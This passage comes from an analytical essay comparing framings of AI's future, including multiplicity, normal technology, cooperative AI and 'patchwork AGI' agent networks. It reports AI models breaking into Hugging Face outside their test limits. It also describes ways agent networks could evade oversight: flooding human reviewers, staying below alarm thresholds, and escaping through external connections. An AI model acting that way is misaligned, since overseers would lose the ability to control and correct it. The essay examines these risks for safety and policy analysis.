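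The researchers then built a complete system that reused nine functions from earlier successful programs and combined suggestions from several models. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because they could respond to a failure during a trial, while the people had to finish their programs in advance.

The system also handled new instructions better than vision-language-action models did. Fu and colleagues ran 30 simulated household tasks in which they changed the instruction so that the robot had to handle a different object. Their system succeeded about 16 per cent of the time, and the best of three vision-language-action models less than 1 per cent. When they swapped the positions of objects instead, that model did slightly better than their system, succeeding 25 per cent of the time compared with 20. None of these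 success rates is high enough for paid work, but the results suggest that writing programs helps most when a robot has to do something it wasn't trained for.

A person can read a program before a robot runs it, which is an advantage over a network with billions of parameters. But reading it won't reveal every problem. A robot running a sensible program can still knock over a glass if the image-recognition function the program calls returns the wrong location for the glass.

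Newer models have made this approach more capable. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), an overview of coding agents for robots, describes agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra that write planning programs that also work on unseen problems. Another agent wrote a controller for Push-T, a block-pushing task, without demonstrations. In a system called ENPIRE, agents reset the scene, run a policy on a real robot, check the result and improve the policy. People did the resetting and checking for the 96-robot fleet.

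This work fits multiplicity less well than Goldberg's involvement would suggest. Fu and colleagues describe their idea as using coding agents to "replace the human engineer". People can correct the robot between attempts, but the system doesn't require them to. The agents write programs, keep the useful parts and build on them. That is some of a robotics researcher's job, so the work is closer to the singularity column of the table.

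### Did multiplicity lead to these projects?

Cost and reliability explain most of these choices. Companies were already using remote supervisors before Hoque and colleagues wrote their paper, and donations from Google, Siemens, Toyota Research Institute and Autodesk helped pay for the research. A warehouse manager who has never heard of multiplicity would still want each supervisor to cover more robots. Zhai and colleagues give a similar reason for their work, describing human labour as a central bottleneck in training robots.

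Goldberg also has practical reasons for favouring conventional engineering. He doubts that the public and investors will wait long for general-purpose robots. He told 80,000 Hours that exaggerated expectations could create a bubble, and that research funding could dry up for years after it burst. Putting useful robots to work would help prevent that, whatever role people eventually have.

The framing probably had some influence on which questions researchers asked. Hoque and colleagues were affiliated with Berkeley's "People and Robots" initiative, which Goldberg has directed. Many robotics papers report only how often the robot succeeds, but theirs also reported the human effort behind each success. The National Robotics Initiative is a clearer example, because roboticists who wanted its grants had a reason to propose robots that work with people. But some of them would probably have built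 such robots anyway, since factories and hospitals need machines that are safe to stand next to.

What researchers do once robots need less help is a better test of the framing's influence. In the largest fleet experiment, they stopped collecting human corrections and then compared the robots with people working alone. A supporter of multiplicity would also have tested mixed teams, to see whether a person and a robot could package phones better together than either could alone. The evidence on mixed teams is generally disappointing, so the answer might well have been no, but the experiment would have tested Goldberg's idea instead of only reducing labour.

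### What multiplicity leaves out

Goldberg says little in his essay about machines that cooperate without people or act outside their instructions. He argues that today's systems would deteriorate if people stopped providing input, but that wouldn't prevent a group of agents from doing serious damage in an afternoon. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting outside the limits of their test, and multiplicity doesn't explain why machines do this or how to stop them.

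Having robots call for help doesn't solve this problem either. If all of a robot's networks make the same mistake, their outputs match and the robot appears confident. The allocation rule in *Fleet-DAgger* may then leave it without a supervisor, even when one is free, unless the robot is also stuck or at risk of getting stuck. A machine pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend might also have a reason not to call for help.

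People who fear losing control would therefore send some supervisors to check robots that seem to be doing well. Return on human effort penalizes such checks. In the earlier example, another 10,000 time steps of checking would lower the score from about 2.5 to 1.7 if the fleet completed the same number of tasks. A company that used only this measure would have an incentive to cut checks that might catch a rare but dangerous failure.

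Supporters of both framings have good reasons to work on human oversight. Someone who expects a singularity wants people to be able to notice and stop a machine that goes wrong, while a supporter of multiplicity wants people to remain useful partners to machines. Both need ways to decide which of a machine's actions a person should review, and records that the person can understand. Rules for assigning supervisors to robots could be adapted to software agents if random checks were added.

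Both sides also need evaluations that separate what a machine can do from what people have done for it. Fu and colleagues did this by removing the ready-made commands and measuring how much performance fell. Researchers worried about recursive self-improvement can use the results to track how close machines are to doing an engineer's job, while Goldberg's supporters can use them to find the parts of that job where people still make the most difference.

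## What other framings have been proposed?

Other critics besides Goldberg have offered the field a different story. They disagree about how fast AI will advance, and some expect a different kind of intelligence explosion. They also disagree about whether people will keep an important role by default or will have to secure one.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known rival to multiplicity. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over several decades, and think people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Like Goldberg, they use their phrase to describe AI today, predict its future, and recommend how people should treat it.

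Their prediction depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan explained them in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), using software engineering as his example. First the models improve. Companies then turn them into products such as coding agents, and early users learn how to use them. Finally, industries reorganise around the technology. He thinks the last step takes decades and hasn't really started even in software.

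Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. A single steam engine used to drive all the machines through gears and belts, and owners at first replaced it with an electric generator, which didn't work well. A better generator would not have saved them much time, because the gains came when they carried power to wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

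Narayanan and Kapoor gave a more recent example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Then GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically, and their use rose sharply. The example also shows that adoption can be quick when a company makes the change for its users.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more intelligent system must be a more powerful one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is how well a system does a task, and power, which is how much it can change the world. An AI system could invest better than any person and still have no power over anyone's savings until somebody gave it access to an account.

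Luuk makes a similar distinction, and his simulations suggest how much it could matter. In a digital field with fast experiments, a highly intelligent agent made all the available gains 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When both had to wait for permission to test ten of the hypotheses, the highly intelligent agent was only 2.8 times as fast. But Luuk's agents always waited for permission, unlike the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. A more capable system may also be better at getting around restrictions, so limits on power work only as well as the security that enforces them.

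In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, even without first giving it the right goals. That now looks too confident, even if the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of ordinary security. They recommend that policy focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from unforeseen events. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

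The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the main bottlenecks are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This answer works well for hospitals and courts, which will take years to change how they work, but it is much weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use its own agents the day it finishes them. The feedback behind an intelligence explosion could therefore avoid most of those delays.

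Alexander also disputed their prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. He argued that evolution had no reason to perfect human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from our tools, including AI, not our biology. A forecasting contest could still prove them wrong even if the people in it can use AI, because the experiments on mixed teams found that people who work with a better machine often do worse than the machine alone.

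### What Narayanan has said since AI research sped up

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their framework. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

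Narayanan went into more detail in September, after Anthropic published its index of the research that Claude leads. He argued that people can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole research process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. He also warned that researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so each could produce more while the field slowed down.

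METR's November report only partly supports him. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used Claude as an assistant, but progress had sped up anyway, so the lack of full automation is little reassurance that progress will be slow.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the work. He thinks governments should regulate AI research that runs in a closed loop without people, which he considers a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses. His position has therefore moved closer to that of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although he still doubts that even full self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

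### The case against imitating people

Narayanan expects people to remain necessary because some work is hard to specify. Other critics think bad choices about what to build could displace people. Divya Siddarth and six colleagues argued this in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They criticized the dominant vision of AI for making machines compete with people, prizing autonomy and giving control to a small engineering elite. In their view, it also wrongly treats intelligence as something a machine can have by itself, when human intelligence is largely social.

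They wanted funders to support a variety of systems that help people cooperate, and cited Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. In one Taiwanese project, people vote on short statements by other participants. Software groups those who vote alike and highlights the statements that win support across the groups. Officials used the process in 2015 to look for common ground on regulating Uber. A better language model could summarise the results, but it couldn't replace the voters, because the purpose is to find out what they can accept.

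ChatGPT appeared less than a year later, and large, centrally controlled models have since advanced far more than projects like these. Funders who had followed the advice strictly would have missed much of that progress. Siddarth and colleagues also argued that such systems concentrate power in a few companies. The models' success does not weaken that argument, because if they do concentrate power, they will concentrate more of it when they work well.

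The economist Erik Brynjolfsson explained in *The Turing Trap* (2022) why incentives favour building machines that imitate people. He asks readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece, such as herding sheep and making pottery. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or jet travel. Most of the gains since then came from doing things nobody could do before. The trap is that machines that only copy people also weaken workers' bargaining power, and people without economic power may lose the political power to change course.

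Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesses and governments all reward the imitation of human abilities too much. Human performance gives researchers an obvious target, and a manager finds it easier to replace one worker than to redesign a whole process. The US tax system also favours equipment over labour. If a job costs $100 before tax when a person does it and $110 when a machine does, a tax of 30 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment raises those costs to $130 and $115.50, so the company will choose the machine even though it uses more resources.

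Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object that automating one person's work can extend what another person can do. Navigation software imitated London taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A funder who rejected the software as imitation would have missed this benefit. Brynjolfsson accepts that automation is often valuable and objects only that incentives favour it too heavily. Taxing labour and equipment equally would correct part of the imbalance without requiring officials to decide which inventions count as imitation.

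None of this rules out machines surpassing people. If they did, the trap would be harder to escape because fewer workers would have any bargaining power.

### Markets and cooperation

Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Siddarth's co-authors, wants researchers to design whole systems of people and machines instead of artificial minds. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy that showed white spots, which suggested a raised risk of Down syndrome. Jordan discovered that the statistics behind the warning came from an older study with a lower-resolution machine, so the spots were probably only noise that the newer machine could pick up. The doctors needed a system that tracked where the data came from and whether it applied to this patient, rather than more intelligence.

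He developed the economic side of the idea in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). A navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street causes a traffic jam there, even if it predicts each journey well. The app has to divide scarce road space among people with different needs, which is the kind of problem markets address.

Markets also matter when some participants know more than others. Suppose a trial costs a drug company $20 million and a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If approval is worth $200 million, the company loses $10 million on average by testing a drug it knows is useless. If approval is worth $2 billion, the company gains $80 million on average. A regulator could remove the temptation by changing what the company pays or earns, but better statistical software wouldn't.

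A market gives more weight to people with more money, and it could keep running if software agents did all the buying and selling. Jordan responds to the first problem by making social welfare an explicit aim from the start. People's welfare would then continue to count even if they were no longer workers. He says little about an intelligence explosion in this proposal because he thinks imitating human intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving these problems.

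Cooperative AI is a research programme that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that many of AI's famous successes came in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In most of life, people's interests overlap only partly. Dafoe and colleagues therefore proposed studying how machines could understand others, communicate, make credible commitments and support institutions. They wanted machines to cooperate with one another and with people, and to help people cooperate with each other.

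Credible commitments could help AI companies escape the dilemma that keeps them racing. But a machine that can make credible promises can also make threats, and a group may cooperate at other people's expense, as when sellers fix prices.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge these dangers. They hope that a greater ability to resist coercion will largely offset a greater ability to coerce, while improvements in cooperation add up. That seems plausible between two companies with similar AI, but less so between a company's negotiating agent and a customer who has none.

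### An explosion without a single mind

James Evans, another co-author of *How AI Fails Us*, still thinks of intelligence as social but now expects an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that one machine will improve itself until it dominates everyone. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new kinds of groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but he was part of an accounting system that could do things no scribe could do alone.

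They see the same pattern inside today's reasoning models. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found that the models worked through hard problems in something like a conversation, with different perspectives questioning and correcting one another. They prompted and amplified this conversation to test whether it helped, and concluded that it accounted for the models' greater accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational.

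This is good evidence that arguing with oneself improves reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single superior mind, because one company can train, own and copy a model that reasons this way. A machine that debates with itself could look exactly like Good's ultraintelligent machine from the outside.

The historical argument is stronger, since people have achieved far more together than any individual could. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

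Salvaggio's objection to large groups of identical agents applies here too. Evans and colleagues want designers to build in specialised roles, hierarchy and disagreement, for example by appointing a devil's advocate. That might help if each role led to different mistakes, but telling a model to disagree doesn't give it knowledge that the other copies lack.

To keep these groups safe, they propose "institutional alignment", which would give agents institutions similar to a courtroom. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. An AI system in a government labour department might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while other systems checked the government's own.

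They insist that people remain in the loop, but this would be difficult at the scale they describe. With a trillion agents and eight billion people, there would be 125 agents for every person. Checking each agent for one minute a day would take every person more than two hours. Other machines would therefore do most of the checking. People might still hold the final authority, but only if they could understand what those machines reported.

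### When collaboration is the danger

Goldberg's essay presents collaboration as the reassuring alternative to the singularity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how collaboration could itself produce a system that nobody controls. In this scenario, which the paper calls "patchwork AGI", general intelligence would appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

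Their example is a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. With enough agents and a wide enough range of skills, the network might do any task that people can routinely do.

Cost gives companies a reason to build such networks. Suppose a powerful model costs $1 per task and a specialised one costs one cent. If the cheaper model can handle 90 per cent of the tasks, a company that assigns each task to the right model pays about 11 cents per task on average. Shared communication standards make these networks easier to build by letting agents find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to coordinate existing agents. People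 might not notice either kind of change at once, because no company would have a single new model to test.

They also allow that the network could improve itself rapidly by optimising its parts and the connections between them. So an intelligence explosion would still be possible without a single mind.

Including people would not make the network safe either. Tomašev and colleagues generally expect people to coordinate and verify the agents' work, but they also consider a network that sets its own goals and hires people for narrow jobs, such as tasks in the physical world. Goldberg's definition of multiplicity does not exclude this arrangement, in which people and machines work together, much as he recommends, but the machines are in charge.

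The proposed remedy is to have agents trade inside a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents might have to put down a deposit that they would lose if they caused harm. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic "circuit breakers" like those stock exchanges use in a crash would slow or stop it.

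Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four missed one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through if the failures were independent, but one in ten would if all four missed the same events. Tomašev and colleagues state this condition, but they also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to conflict. Copies might also share a weakness, and monitors built on the same model might share it too.

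They admit that the market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and that every connection is a possible way out. A capable network could send human checkers more decisions than they could review. It might also learn to keep its activity just below the level that triggers an alarm, so they want to keep some triggers secret. Even so, they think visible transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of a single AGI.

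The patchwork may never be needed if individual models become general first. Tomašev and colleagues wrote when most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, and models have improved greatly since. They reply that specialists may remain cheaper even if the best models fall in price, and that several AGIs dealing with one another would need the same safeguards.

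People can take this danger seriously without believing that the explosion has begun. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal post by an OpenAI employee, Tomašev's co-author Sébastien Krier was among those sceptical of METR's findings about Anthropic.

### How the framings compare

The table includes multiplicity for comparison. When a framing includes a role for people, that role usually depends on choices people have not yet made.

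| Framing | Does it deny rapid self-improvement? | Does it give people a lasting role? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Not necessarily | Yes, as partners, though its definition doesn't say who is in charge |
| AI as normal technology | It rejects a fast takeoff, but Narayanan now allows for a possible break | Yes, in controlling AI and doing work that is hard to specify |
| *How AI Fails Us* | No; it opposes autonomous general intelligence as a goal | Yes, if funders support systems that depend on participation |
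| The Turing Trap | No | Only if incentives stop favouring replacement |
| Jordan's collective infrastructure | No; it treats human-like AI as a separate question | Yes, as the people whose welfare the system serves |
| Cooperative AI | No | Not guaranteed; it aims to help people and machines reach agreements |
| Plural intelligence explosion | No; it expects one among groups of people and agents | Yes, within institutions, though machines would do most of the checking |
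| Patchwork AGI | No; it proposes ways to slow it down | Uncertain; people may supervise the network or work for it |
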